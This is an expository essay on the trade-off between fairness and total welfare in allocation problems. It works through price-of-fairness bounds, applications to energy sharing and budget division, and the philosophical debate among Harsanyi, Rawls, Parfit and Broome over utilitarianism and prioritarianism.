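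A lottery over the order of repairs lets the planner share the risk of being last. The egalitarian solution serves Bob first with a probability of 40%, Charles with 50% and Ann with 10%, and each of them expects to wait 7.1 hours. Total expected waiting time rises from 16 hours to 21.3. A planner who maximises the sum rejects the lottery, because any order other than the 16-hour one increases the total wait. Ann also has a reasonable complaint, because her one-hour job delays the others so little. Giving each of the six possible orders the same probability would reduce her expected wait to 5.5 hours, with 7 for Bob and 7.5 for Charles.

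After any of these draws, one colleague still waits ten hours. Similarly, the coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4) gives both people the same expected utility but leaves one with four times the other's utility afterwards. A planner who wants equal expectations chooses the toss, and one who wants equal results chooses (2, 2). Pivato and Mongin distinguish these two forms of egalitarianism and defend a compromise between them.

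The difference matters less when the same decision comes up many times. If Ana and Ben faced the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2) every week, they could alternate. Ana would average 3 and Ben 1.5, as with the coin, but neither would depend on luck. Alternating isn't possible when the decision is made only once, as with a single dose of a drug.

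## How much total welfare fairness costs

If the planner gives Ben half the unit instead of a fifth, total utility falls from 2.236 to 2.121, a loss of 5.1%. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, gave this kind of loss its name and defined it as a share of the largest possible total:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair outcome) ÷ largest total

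Maximising the total also causes a loss, which falls on the worst-off participant. The *price of efficiency* is the percentage by which the lowest utility under the chosen outcome falls short of the lowest utility under maximin. Ben's utility is 0.447 when the planner maximises the sum and 0.894 under maximin, so the price of efficiency is 50%.

| Objective | Total utility | Price of fairness | Ben's utility | Price of efficiency |
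|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.236 | 0% | 0.447 | 50% |
| α = 0.5 | 2.188 | 2.1% | 0.622 | 30.5% |
| Nash welfare | 2.121 | 5.1% | 0.707 | 20.9% |
| α = 2 | 2.027 | 9.4% | 0.783 | 12.4% |
| Maximin | 1.789 | 20% | 0.894 | 0% |

The first steps away from maximising the sum lower the total only slightly. Moving from the sum to an α of 0.5 raises Ben's utility by 39% and lowers the total by 2.1%, while moving from an α of 2 to maximin raises his utility by 14% and lowers the total by another 10.6 percentage points. Starting from the division with the largest total, the first small amount Ana gives up lowers her utility by almost exactly as much as it raises Ben's, and each further amount lowers the total by more. With the linear utility functions 2x and x, Ana loses two units of utility for every unit Ben gains, so even the first step lowers the total by as much as it raises Ben's utility.

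These percentages are meaningful only if utility has a meaningful zero. If Ana and Ben each had 10 units of utility from other things, equal shares would still lower the total by 0.115 units, but that would be only 0.5% of it. The price of fairness also gives a unit of Ben's utility the same weight as a unit of Ana's. A prioritarian can accept that equal shares lower the total without accepting that they make things worse.

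### How bad can it get?

Bertsimas and colleagues became interested in the question because of air traffic. When bad weather disrupts flights, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which planes wait. Delays added an estimated $10 billion to American passenger airlines' direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Researchers had devised many ways of scheduling flights to minimise the total cost, but hardly any came into use, apparently because some airlines would have done worse than under existing practice. Since a schedule has to be adopted to save any money, it is useful to know how much of the saving would be lost by choosing one that airlines find more acceptable.

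Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how large the price could be if we know only the number of people, n. They assumed that the feasible set is convex and that everyone has the same maximum utility. The price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n for Nash welfare, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

Their version of max-min fairness first divides each person's utility by the most that person could get, so with two people it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, not the plain maximin in the table above. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) later found the exact worst case for Nash welfare, which is slightly lower unless √n is a whole number.

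| Number of people | Nash welfare, 2011 bound | Nash welfare, exact worst case | Normalised max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The proof for Nash welfare starts by scaling utilities so that everyone's maximum is 1. Call the utilities at the Nash outcome u₁*, …, uₙ*. No feasible change from there can produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses, which means that all feasible utilities satisfy

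u₁/u₁* + … + uₙ/uₙ* ≤ n

For two people, this condition describes a straight line that touches the frontier at the Nash outcome, with the whole feasible set on one side. The largest total on that side of the line, with nobody above 1, is therefore an upper bound on the largest feasible total. Finding this bound is a knapsack problem, solved by raising to 1 the person whose utility uses up the least of the limit, then the next person, until the limit is used up. The last step is to find the possible Nash outcome with the biggest gap between this bound and its own total.

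In the worst case for two people, the Nash outcome gives them utilities of 0.683 and 0.5, a total of 1.183. They could have had 1 and 0.268, a total of 1.268, so the Nash total is 6.7% lower. The 2011 proof gives 8.6% because its assumptions allow one person's utility to use up the limit at two different rates, which can't happen in a real problem.

Maximising Nash welfare instead of the sum can reduce total welfare by as much as 81% in a fairly ordinary communication network. Suppose ten links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. Ten users each need a different single link, and ninety users need all ten links. Maximising the sum gives each single-link user one unit and the other ninety users nothing, for a total of 10. Maximising Nash welfare gives each single-link user 0.1 units and each of the others 0.01, for a total of 1.9.

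### When one person could gain more than another

These bounds don't apply to Ana and Ben, because her maximum utility is 2 and his is 1. Dividing her utility by 2 would make the maxima equal, but it would also remove the difference between them, and the price of fairness would be zero. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that such rescaling is harmless when utilities only represent preferences. Rescaling does matter when utilities measure healthy years, minutes of delay or money.

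Bertsimas and colleagues have a second theorem for unequal maxima. If *min*, *max*, *mean* and *sum* refer to the list of everyone's maximum utilities, the price is at most

1 − ((2√n − 1)/n) × (min/max) − 1/n + min/sum for Nash welfare, and

1 − (4n/(n + 1)²) × (mean/max) for normalised max-min.

With maxima of 2 and 1, these come to 37.6% and 33.3%. The formulas in "Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness" give an exact worst case of 25% under both rules. Straight-line utilities reach this worst case. If Ana's function is 2x and Ben's is x, both rules give each of them half the unit, for a total of 1.5 instead of 2. Ana and Ben's actual loss is much lower, at 5.1%, because their marginal utility falls.

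The largest share of total welfare that can be lost grows as people's maximum utilities move further apart, but with n people it never exceeds 1 − 1/n under either rule. Both rules guarantee everyone at least 1/n of their maximum, so the total is at least 1/n of the sum of the maxima, and no outcome can have a total larger than that sum. With two people, the loss is at most half.

Plain maximin has no such limit. The table shows what happens when Ben's function stays at √y and Ana's gets steeper.

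| Ana's utility function | Price under Nash welfare | Price under plain maximin |
|---|---|---|
| √x | 0% | 0% |
| 2√x | 5.1% | 20% |
| 5√x | 16.8% | 61.5% |
| 10√x | 22.6% | 80.2% |

As Ana's function gets steeper, the loss in total welfare under maximin approaches 100%, while the loss under equal shares always stays below 30%. In the earlier example of the incurably ill person, maximin reduced the total by 91%. The objection that fairness sacrifices too much total welfare may therefore be strong against maximin but weak against Nash welfare.

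### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Fairness does not necessarily sacrifice a larger share of total welfare in larger groups. The bounds rise quickly with the number of people, but they describe the worst case for each group size. If fifty people like Ana and fifty like Ben share the unit, the largest total is 15.8 and equal shares give 15, a loss of 5.1%, the same as for two people. The network with a hundred users lost 81% because ninety of them needed ten times as much capacity as the others for the same benefit.

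*Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) compares worst cases with simulated averages. In its model, people vote on how to divide a budget, and each voter's utility is the share spent on projects they approve. Suppose six residents approve only a park and four approve only a library. Maximising the sum of utilities puts the whole budget into the park, for a total of 6. Maximising Nash welfare puts 60% into the park and 40% into the library, for a total of 5.2, which is 13% lower.

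Michorzewski and colleagues prove that if a rule guarantees each of n voters a utility of at least 1/n, it can't always achieve more than 2/√m of the largest possible total, where m is the number of projects. With 50 projects, that limit is 28%. Maximising Nash welfare always achieves at least 2/√m − 2/m, which is 24% with 50 projects. Nash welfare also gives groups of like-minded voters stronger protection, yet its worst-case total is almost as high as the best possible for a rule that only protects individuals. Large losses arise when every voter approves a single project and most projects have one supporter, because no project can then satisfy several minorities at once.

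The researchers then simulated votes by 1,000 people on 50 projects, using three different models of how preferences arise.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the largest total | Average share in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | at least 24% | 85% to 96% |
| Maximin | 2% | 72% to 95% |

Even in the worst of the simulated votes, maximising Nash welfare achieved 66% of the largest possible total. A simpler rule did even better on average, achieving 93% to 99%. It gives each voter an equal share of the budget and spends that share on whichever of that voter's approved projects has the most support overall. The voters were simulated, and a deeply divided town might come closer to the worst case, but the guarantee is clearly a poor forecast of typical results.

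The bounds can also understate the loss, because they assume a convex feasible set. Suppose the only options give two people utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.01, 0.01). Maximin and Nash welfare both choose the third, which loses 98% of the total. If the planner can toss a coin between the first two options, each person's expected utility is 0.5 and the loss disappears. Bertsimas and colleagues mention wireless networks with severe interference as a practical case where the set may not be convex.

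Indivisible items cause the same difficulty. Suppose Ana and Ben share a van, and each person's utility is the weight of their goods that it carries. Ana has a small parcel and a crate that would fill the van, while Ben has only a small parcel. Under maximin, the van carries only the two parcels and is almost empty. Nicosia, Pacifici and Pferschy (2015), in *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource*, show that the loss in problems like this can approach 100%, but shrinks with the size of the items. If no item takes up more than a tenth of the van, maximin loses at most a tenth of the total. They also prove that with two people, a proportionally fair outcome, if one exists, never has a lower total than the maximin outcome. With three people, its total can be lower.

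### Sharing energy

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* calculates both prices for people who buy electricity through an aggregator, a company that negotiates for a group. The price per unit of electricity rises with the group's total purchases, so each user's consumption raises it for everyone.

In the simplest example, user 1's utility from x units is 3x − x² and user 2's is 6x − 1.5x². The price of a unit equals the number of units bought. (The paper prints the second function as 6x − x², and its discussion swaps the two users, but its table of results fits the functions given here.)

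| Objective | User 1's energy | User 2's energy | User 1's surplus | User 2's surplus | Total surplus | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.187 | 1.125 | 0.281 | 3.375 | 3.656 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.911 | 0.527 | 3.003 | 3.530 | 3.4% |
| Nash welfare | 0.535 | 0.682 | 0.668 | 2.564 | 3.232 | 11.6% |
| α = 2 | 0.620 | 0.435 | 0.822 | 1.867 | 2.689 | 26.4% |
| Maximin | 0.691 | 0.204 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.954 | 46.6% |

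Maximising the sum gives user 2 twelve times user 1's surplus and leaves user 1 with 71% less than under maximin. But maximin reduces the total by almost half, compared with a fifth for Ana and Ben. One reason is that the amount of energy isn't fixed. User 2's purchases raise the price user 1 pays, so a planner who cares only about the lower surplus cuts user 2's purchases sharply, and the group buys 0.90 units instead of 1.31.

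Maximin seems a wasteful way to help user 1. If the planner maximised the total and user 2 then paid 1.547 to user 1, each would have a surplus of 1.828, almost twice what maximin gives them. The model doesn't allow such payments. Where they are possible, and a pound is worth about the same to both users, much of the price of fairness in the table is avoidable.

A larger experiment has almost the same structure as the example of Ana and Ben. It consisted of 1,000 simulations of two classes of ten users each. All the users would consume the same amount if energy were free, and their utility functions differ only by a multiplier, drawn at random from between 1 and 2 for the first class and between 3 and 4 for the second. When the aggregator maximised total surplus, the first class received almost no energy and had almost no surplus. When it maximised Nash welfare, the two classes received nearly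 equal amounts of energy, and almost everyone in the first class gained.

Many users in the second class lost from the change, but some gained, because multipliers vary within the class too and maximising the sum favours users with the highest ones. The paper describes the households that get most under the sum as those more willing and able to pay, so their steep utility functions may reflect income more than need.

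In a separate test with up to 100 simulations for each group size, larger groups lost a larger share of total welfare under fair rules (the price of fairness), though the loss didn't approach 100%. Their worst-off members also fell further below what maximin would have given them (the price of efficiency).

### What energy communities lose in practice

Energy communities are groups of households and businesses that share locally generated power, often from rooftop solar panels. They can usually move money between members, so they can maximise total surplus first and divide it afterwards. Li, Mount and Tong (2024) propose such a pricing scheme in *Decentralized Equitable Energy Access in Energy Communities*. Everyone pays the same price per unit, which the operator sets to maximise total surplus. A fixed charge or credit that differs between households then shifts money towards those who can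 afford the least energy.

Li and colleagues require that no household do worse than it would as an ordinary customer, so members have no reason to leave. In their simulation of 100 households, 75 of them with solar panels, those with small energy budgets gained most. Setting a stricter minimum for the worst-off household still lowers the largest achievable total, partly because households have limited budgets.

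*On the Different Fair Allocations of Economic Benefits for Energy Communities* (2024) models a community of four: a business, a farm with solar panels and two households, one of which has panels. Maximising Nash welfare reduced the group's total annual savings by at most 5.5%, while the consumers with lower demand saved 39% to 49% more than they did when the community maximised the total and didn't redistribute it. That is a large gain in fairness for a small loss in savings, although the community could also have kept the whole total and divided it by a separate formula.

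The choice of formula also matters. The Shapley value pays members according to what they add to the groups they could join. The nucleolus is designed to leave no subgroup with a strong reason to break away. *A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (2026) compares both with a proportional rule, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gains equally and close to 1 when one member gains everything.

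| Rule for dividing the gains | Cases in which a member gained something | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 99.6% | 0.63 |
| Proportional rule | 70.8% | 0.72 |
| Nucleolus | 30.0% | 0.81 |

All three rules have some claim to be fair, yet under the nucleolus most members usually gained nothing from taking part.

A fairness requirement can increase total welfare if the starting point doesn't already maximise it. *Fair Aggregation in Virtual Power Plants* (2026) starts with an aggregator that maximises its own profit. Making prices fairer reduced profit by 2.3%, raised consumers' total utility by 29.4% and raised overall welfare by 0.7%. Making consumers' utilities fairer reduced profit by 6.5% and raised their total utility by 50.5%, but lowered overall welfare by 1.1%. Neither change in welfare is a price of fairness in the strict sense, because the baseline is the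 aggregator's preferred outcome rather than the largest total, but this comparison may be more useful to a regulator.

In the same study, fairer prices cost the aggregator less than fairer utilities and increased total welfare, but they may not help the people a regulator has in mind. Fairer utilities mainly benefited consumers who can't easily shift their electricity use, a group that probably includes many people on low incomes. Fairer prices did not mainly benefit this group.

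### The same fairness at different prices

With indivisible goods, the total welfare lost to fairness depends heavily on how the planner finds a fair allocation. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) tests several methods that all limit envy to a single object. A neural network trained for the task, with a procedure to repair any remaining envy, achieved about 96% of the largest possible total on average. Letting people take turns choosing achieved 92%. Envy-cycle elimination, a standard method that hands out objects one at a time and has people swap bundles when they envy each other in a circle, averaged 79% and sometimes fell to 51%.

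All of these methods meet the same fairness condition, so at least 17 of the 21 percentage points that envy-cycle elimination loses come from the method, not from the fairness condition. Similarly, some of the loss under the kidney points formula came from the formula itself, since a better one improved on it.

Envy-cycle elimination does not specify who receives the next object or which object they get. *Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (2026) finds that making these choices more carefully greatly reduces the average loss of total utility in simulations with two or three people and up to nine objects. The researchers also used real cases from Spliddit, a website that helped people divide goods, but had too few to be confident about the results.

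### Paying for fairness and not getting it

A planner may also give up some of the total without reducing the inequality that prompted the concern. de Winkel, Verdaasdonk and colleagues (2026), in *Group fairness in power systems computation*, simulated a Dutch neighbourhood's electricity grid with real data on consumption and solar production from 2019. When the grid is overloaded, the operator must reduce some households' demand or switch off some of their solar generation, and it pays them compensation. The researchers compared three rules:

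- keeping the total reduction as small as possible
- reducing each household's power in proportion to how much it uses or produces
- keeping the largest reduction for any household as small as possible

They counted a household as doing well if it had few interruptions or received high compensation, and then compared households with and without solar panels. In the main scenario, the second and third rules favoured households with panels. The first rule, which has no fairness aim, came closest to treating the two groups equally, though it slightly favoured households without panels. It also left less demand unmet in total.

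The two fairness rules made individual households more equal. The Gini coefficient for unmet demand was 0.88 under the first rule, 0.75 under the second and 0.72 under the third. But the same two fairness rules increased inequality between groups of households. Households with solar panels did well mainly because only they could receive compensation for lost generation.

These findings depend on the length of the cables between houses and on where the researchers set the threshold for doing well. With shorter cables, the first rule achieved equality between the groups and the other two slightly favoured households without panels. With longer cables, the third rule came closest to equality. The researchers also assumed an unusually low limit on the grid's capacity so that the operator would have to intervene often.

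de Winkel and colleagues had more success when they changed the payments. In the main scenario, households received €0.30 for each kilowatt-hour of solar power they had to forgo, although selling it would have earned them only €0.10. Reducing the compensation to €0.10 narrowed the gap between the groups under all three rules, and under the first rule it disappeared.

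## The case for the sum and the replies to it

Equal shares lower Ana and Ben's total by only 5.1%, but someone who cares only about the total has no reason to accept even a small loss. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for that view in the 1950s. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) distinguish three of them in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*. One relies on separability, Moulin's requirement that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Every alpha-fair objective meets this requirement, so separability alone can't favour the sum. The other two are harder to answer because they start from widely held views about how to make decisions under risk.

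### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Suppose an observer must divide the unit between Ana and Ben, and will then have an equal chance of becoming either of them, tastes included. Harsanyi thought that the morally best division is the one this observer would choose, because people who don't know who they will be can't favour themselves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the premises of this impartial-observer argument roughly as follows:

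- One option is morally better than another if and only if the observer would prefer it.
- The observer follows expected utility theory, which means ranking gambles by their average utility.
- If the observer were certain to become a particular person, they would rank the options by how good they are for that person.

If Ana's share is x, the observer's expected utility is ½ × 2√x + ½ × √(1 − x). This is half the total, so both are largest when Ana gets 0.8. The observer's expected utility is then 1.118, compared with 1.061 under equal shares and 0.894 under maximin. Harsanyi saw no need for a separate premise that everyone counts equally. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he equates social welfare with "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals", because that mean is the expected utility of someone with an equal chance of being anyone.

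Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their own position, but argued that they would choose by maximin, which gives Ben 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) places Lara Buchak's view between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Her observer gives extra weight to the worse possibilities. If the worse position counts twice as much as the better one, the observer divides the unit equally. The answer therefore depends on how cautious someone should be when their whole life is at stake. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that utility already reflects people's dislike of risk, but then we need to know what the utility numbers measure.

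### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave another argument that doesn't need an imaginary observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises in terms of what is good for people:

1. For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person follows expected utility theory.
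2. The planner's ranking of gambles by how good they are overall does so too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved that a planner who accepts all three must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities. Comparing two coin tosses, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do, shows why. The comparison works for any share for Ana and any share for Ben.

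| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ana and Ben both get their shares | neither gets anything |
| Second toss | only Ana gets her share | only Ben gets his share |

Under either toss, each person has a 50% chance of getting their share. The tosses are therefore equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben, so the third premise makes them equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of a toss is the average value of its two outcomes. If W is the overall value and we set it to 0 when neither gets anything, then

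½ W(both) = ½ W(only Ana) + ½ W(only Ben)

Doubling both sides gives W(both) = W(only Ana) + W(only Ben). The third premise requires the planner to rank gambles that affect only Ana according to her own good. If two functions rank all gambles the same way by their averages, they can differ only in their zero point and unit, so W(only Ana) must be a fixed multiple of Ana's utility. The same is true for Ben, so the overall value is a weighted sum of their utilities.

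Any planner who uses a different kind of rule has to give up a premise. Suppose each share is worth 1 to the person who gets it. A planner who maximises the expected lowest utility, or the expected product of utilities, scores the first toss at 0.5 and the second at 0, although each person has the same prospects in both. Applying Nash welfare to expected utilities avoids this but breaks the second premise. In the earlier choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), it led the planner to prefer a coin toss to either option, but under expected utility theory a coin toss can't be better than both of its possible outcomes.

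The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A planner who always counts Ben's utility twice satisfies all three premises and gives him half the unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Unlike the theorem, this principle requires the planner to compare levels of well-being between people.

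A planner can't avoid the result by slightly weakening the third premise. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* proves that small violations of unanimity still leave something close to a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) considers people who can't rank every pair of options, so each has several utility functions instead of one. It characterises rules that respect forms of unanimity overlooked in earlier work.

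### Are the numbers amounts of welfare?

Sen and Weymark's objection to utilities inferred from gambles, described earlier, also applies to Harsanyi's theorem. Adding up such utilities need not mean adding up welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with two outcomes that have the same total welfare, one in which two people have 5 units each and one in which they have 10 and 0. Suppose the utilities that correctly rank gambles are the square roots of welfare. They add up to 4.47 in the first outcome and 3.16 in the second, so the planner prefers the equal outcome. All three of Harsanyi's premises hold, but this planner gives priority to the worse off.

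The theorem does establish a link between risk and inequality. If a cautious person should give extra weight to the chance of a very bad life, a planner must give extra weight to people who have very bad lives. Harsanyi needs a further premise to reach the plain sum of welfare. This premise, *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, is that the better of two gambles for a person is always the one with the higher expected welfare. An even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it would then be as good as keeping what you have.

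Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight, and most people would probably agree. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. The theorem and the principle of impartiality together imply that the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, and risk neutrality stands out because it treats gains and losses symmetrically. This symmetry seems a weak reason to stake a whole life on a coin toss.

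If we reject the hypothesis, the observer's choice changes too. An observer who ranked gambles by the average square root of welfare would give Ben 0.39 of the unit, the same share he gets under alpha-fairness with α = 0.5.

Harsanyi never really answered the objection. In a reply that Greaves quotes, he accused Sen of a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for agreeing to add up the numbers but refusing to call them welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) answer the objection by adding to the theorem's assumptions until the conclusion has a utilitarian meaning. They present this as an answer to Sen, not as proof that utilitarianism is true.

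Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that words such as "well-being" had no definite quantitative meaning before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but there may have been no fact about how much better. She compares this with the size of cubic packages. Everyone can see which package is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If well-being is like this, Harsanyi was free to measure it through gambles, and on that measure a weighted sum follows from his premises.

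This may clear Harsanyi of a mistake, but it weakens the case for the sum. If usage doesn't settle what an equal gain in welfare is, a critic could choose another measure, on which the same planner gives priority to the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several, including how many years in one condition are as good as a year in another. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe it, the objection is technical, so a person can accept it and still believe that planners should maximise total welfare, but would need a different argument for that view.

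### Does priority count the same thing twice?

Harsanyi also objected to applying a concave function to people's utilities, as alpha-fairness does, because he thought this took account of falling marginal utility twice. Suppose two people have £100 and £400, and each person's utility is the square root of their money. An extra pound adds about 0.05 to the poorer person's utility and 0.025 to the richer person's, so a planner who maximises the sum of utilities already gives a pound twice as much weight when it goes to the poorer person. If the planner instead maximises the sum of the square roots of the utilities, the pound gets 2.8 times as much weight.

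He would be right about a planner whose only reason for the second function was that poor people get more out of a pound. Prioritarians have a different reason. As Otsuka explains in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, their view, which Parfit named the priority view in a 1991 lecture, is about gains in well-being, not money. The first square root describes how much welfare money produces, and the second describes how much that welfare matters morally.

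A planner can give priority to people who have less without relying on diminishing marginal utility. With the straight-line utility functions 2x and x, marginal utility never falls, so the planner has no decline to count even once. They could still think that a unit of welfare matters more when Ben gets it, because he has less.

Broome doubts that we can separate the size of a benefit from its moral importance. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of people's welfare becomes a utilitarian if we relabel those square roots as "welfare". Prioritarians reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a measure of welfare should be plausible independently of the moral ranking it supports. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, adds that doubts like Broome's would undermine egalitarianism too, since egalitarians also think that a smaller benefit can do more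 to improve an outcome.

Harsanyi's charge is stronger when the planner learns people's utilities from gambles. If those utilities already reflect an aversion to low welfare, applying a second concave function may give the badly off more weight than the planner intended.

### What is wrong with giving Ben a fifth?

Rawls, Parfit and Broome have each influenced the moral case against maximising the sum, but their objections don't all condemn the same thing.

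In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that utilitarians reason about a whole society as one person reasons about their own life. Ana may sensibly accept a painful operation now for a longer life later, because she gets the benefit herself. But moving from equal shares to the largest total raises her utility by 0.375 and lowers Ben's by 0.260, and her gain does not compensate him for his loss. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

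This objection is to how Ben's share of 0.2 is justified, not to its size. It wouldn't apply if Ben had willingly sold the rest to Ana. It does apply to Harsanyi's observer, who accepts the risk of being Ben in return for the chance of being Ana, because the real Ben never took that risk. But a planner who maximises Nash welfare also weighs Ana's gains against Ben's losses, with different weights. We therefore need a further principle besides this objection to decide how much Ben should get.

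On Parfit's priority view, Ben's one-fifth share is itself wrong, because even slight priority for the worse-off person would raise it, as it did under alpha-fairness.

People who agree that the worse off matter more can still disagree about how much priority to give them, even in the case most closely associated with the priority view. In that case, which Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a family with one healthy and one seriously ill child is choosing where to live. In the city, the healthy child's welfare would be 20 and the ill child's 10. In the suburb, the figures would be 25 and 9. The total favours the suburb by 34 to 30, and Parfit offers the priority view as a reason to choose the city. However, Nash welfare also favours the suburb, because 25 × 9 is more than 20 × 10, and alpha-fairness favours the city only when α is above about 1.9.

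In *Fairness* (1990), Broome separates claims from other reasons for giving somebody a good. A claim is a reason owed to the person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Ana's greater enjoyment of the good is a reason to give it to her, but not necessarily a claim. If an aunt left the good to Ana and Ben equally, fairness requires half each, but if Ana paid four-fifths of the price and Ben paid the rest, he should get a fifth. On this account, a planner who gives Ben 0.2 without considering his claim is at fault, though a large enough gain in total welfare could outweigh the unfairness.

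### A prize and a coin

Broome's account also helps with an example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. A planner has one indivisible prize, worth 1 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and can either give it to Ana outright or toss a coin for it. The total is 1 whatever happens, so a planner who maximises the sum is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

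Expected utility theory rules this out, because if giving Ana the prize is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, a coin toss between those outcomes can't be better than either. Diamond therefore rejected Harsanyi's second premise, about social choices, but accepted the first, about individuals. Harsanyi replied that planners should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else.

The priority view doesn't favour the toss over giving Ana the prize if the planner applies it to final outcomes. One person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 either way, so the square roots add up to 1. If the planner applies it to expected utilities instead, the toss scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 and giving Ana the prize scores 1.

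Broome argues that the toss has value because, when people have equal claims to something indivisible, an equal chance partly satisfies each claim. He reconciles this with expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ana wins a fair toss" and "the planner hands Ana the prize" are different outcomes, because only the second treats Ben unfairly. If that treatment lowers Ben's utility by 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.9, and even a planner who maximises the sum prefers to toss the coin. The fuller description also explains why the planner shouldn't toss again after Ana wins, since Ben has had his chance.

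The danger is that someone could rescue expected utility theory from any counterexample by adding a detail to the outcomes. In Diamond's case the added detail seems real. But it defends maximising the sum only if unfairness counts as a loss of utility, and that loss may be too small to change the decision. If the prize were worth 2 to Ana, a planner who maximises the sum would toss the coin only if being passed over lowered Ben's utility by more than 0.5.

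### When both people prefer the gamble

The most serious problem for prioritarians arises when everyone affected would rather take a risk. Suppose a coin toss would give either Ana or Ben a welfare of 10 and the other 0. The alternative would give each of them 4 for certain. Both prefer the toss, because it gives them an expected welfare of 5. The table shows what different planners would choose.

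| What the planner maximises | Coin toss | 4 each for certain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total welfare | 10 | 8 | toss |
| Sum of square roots of final welfare | 3.16 | 4 | 4 each |
| Sum of square roots of expected welfare | 4.47 | 4 | toss |

A prioritarian who looks at final outcomes overrules two people who both prefer the coin toss, and would choose any guaranteed amount above 2.5 each over it. A prioritarian who looks at expected welfare respects their preference and chooses the toss. But this planner knows in advance that the result will be either (10, 0) or (0, 10), and ranks both below the rejected (4, 4).

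The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that any planner who favours moving welfare from better-off to worse-off people has to choose between the same two principles as prioritarians, so egalitarians face this choice too. A planner who maximises total welfare doesn't have to choose if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. This is the best argument for maximising the sum, because both principles are very plausible.

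Parfit accepts that planners should sometimes choose an act that lowers everyone's expected welfare. In one of his cases, Tom and Ted are equally likely to be the badly off one. One act would leave the badly off man at 20 and the other man at 80, and a second act would leave them at 10 and 91. Each man's expected welfare is 50 under the first act and 50.5 under the second. But we know that the second act will be worse for whoever is badly off, and Parfit thinks it doesn't matter that we don't know which man that is. In the coin toss between 10 and 0, somebody is also certain to end up with nothing.

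This reply is persuasive when one person's good luck is another's bad luck, but much less so when their fortunes rise and fall together. In another of Parfit's cases, the numbers are the same, but Tom and Ted will either both be badly off or both be well off. The second act may turn out better for both, but Parfit holds that prioritarians should still choose the first.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue this point using the example of a single patient, Anandi, who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone knows which.

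| Treatment for | Welfare if severe | Welfare if slight | Expected welfare | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

Treating the slight impairment gives Anandi the higher expected welfare, and no one else is affected. A prioritarian who applies a square root to final welfare would treat the severe impairment instead, and would choose the same way between two patients, each certain to have one of the impairments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that treating the two cases alike ignores the separateness of persons, because only the two patients have competing claims. Rawls made the same complaint against utilitarians, and here it applies to one version of the priority view.

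Some prioritarians answer that priority is for settling conflicts between people, so it doesn't apply to Anandi. Others think it does, because helping her is more urgent if she turns out to be badly off. The first answer fits the original complaint better, since Ben objects to losing out to Ana, not to how he would plan his own life.

A similar rule has the planner find, for each possible outcome, the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then average these levels. With the square root, (10, 0) is as good as 2.5 each, so the planner still chooses 4 each over the toss. If the planner considers only Anandi, the level is her own welfare, so the planner treats the slight impairment. The drawback is that the decision can depend on people it doesn't affect.

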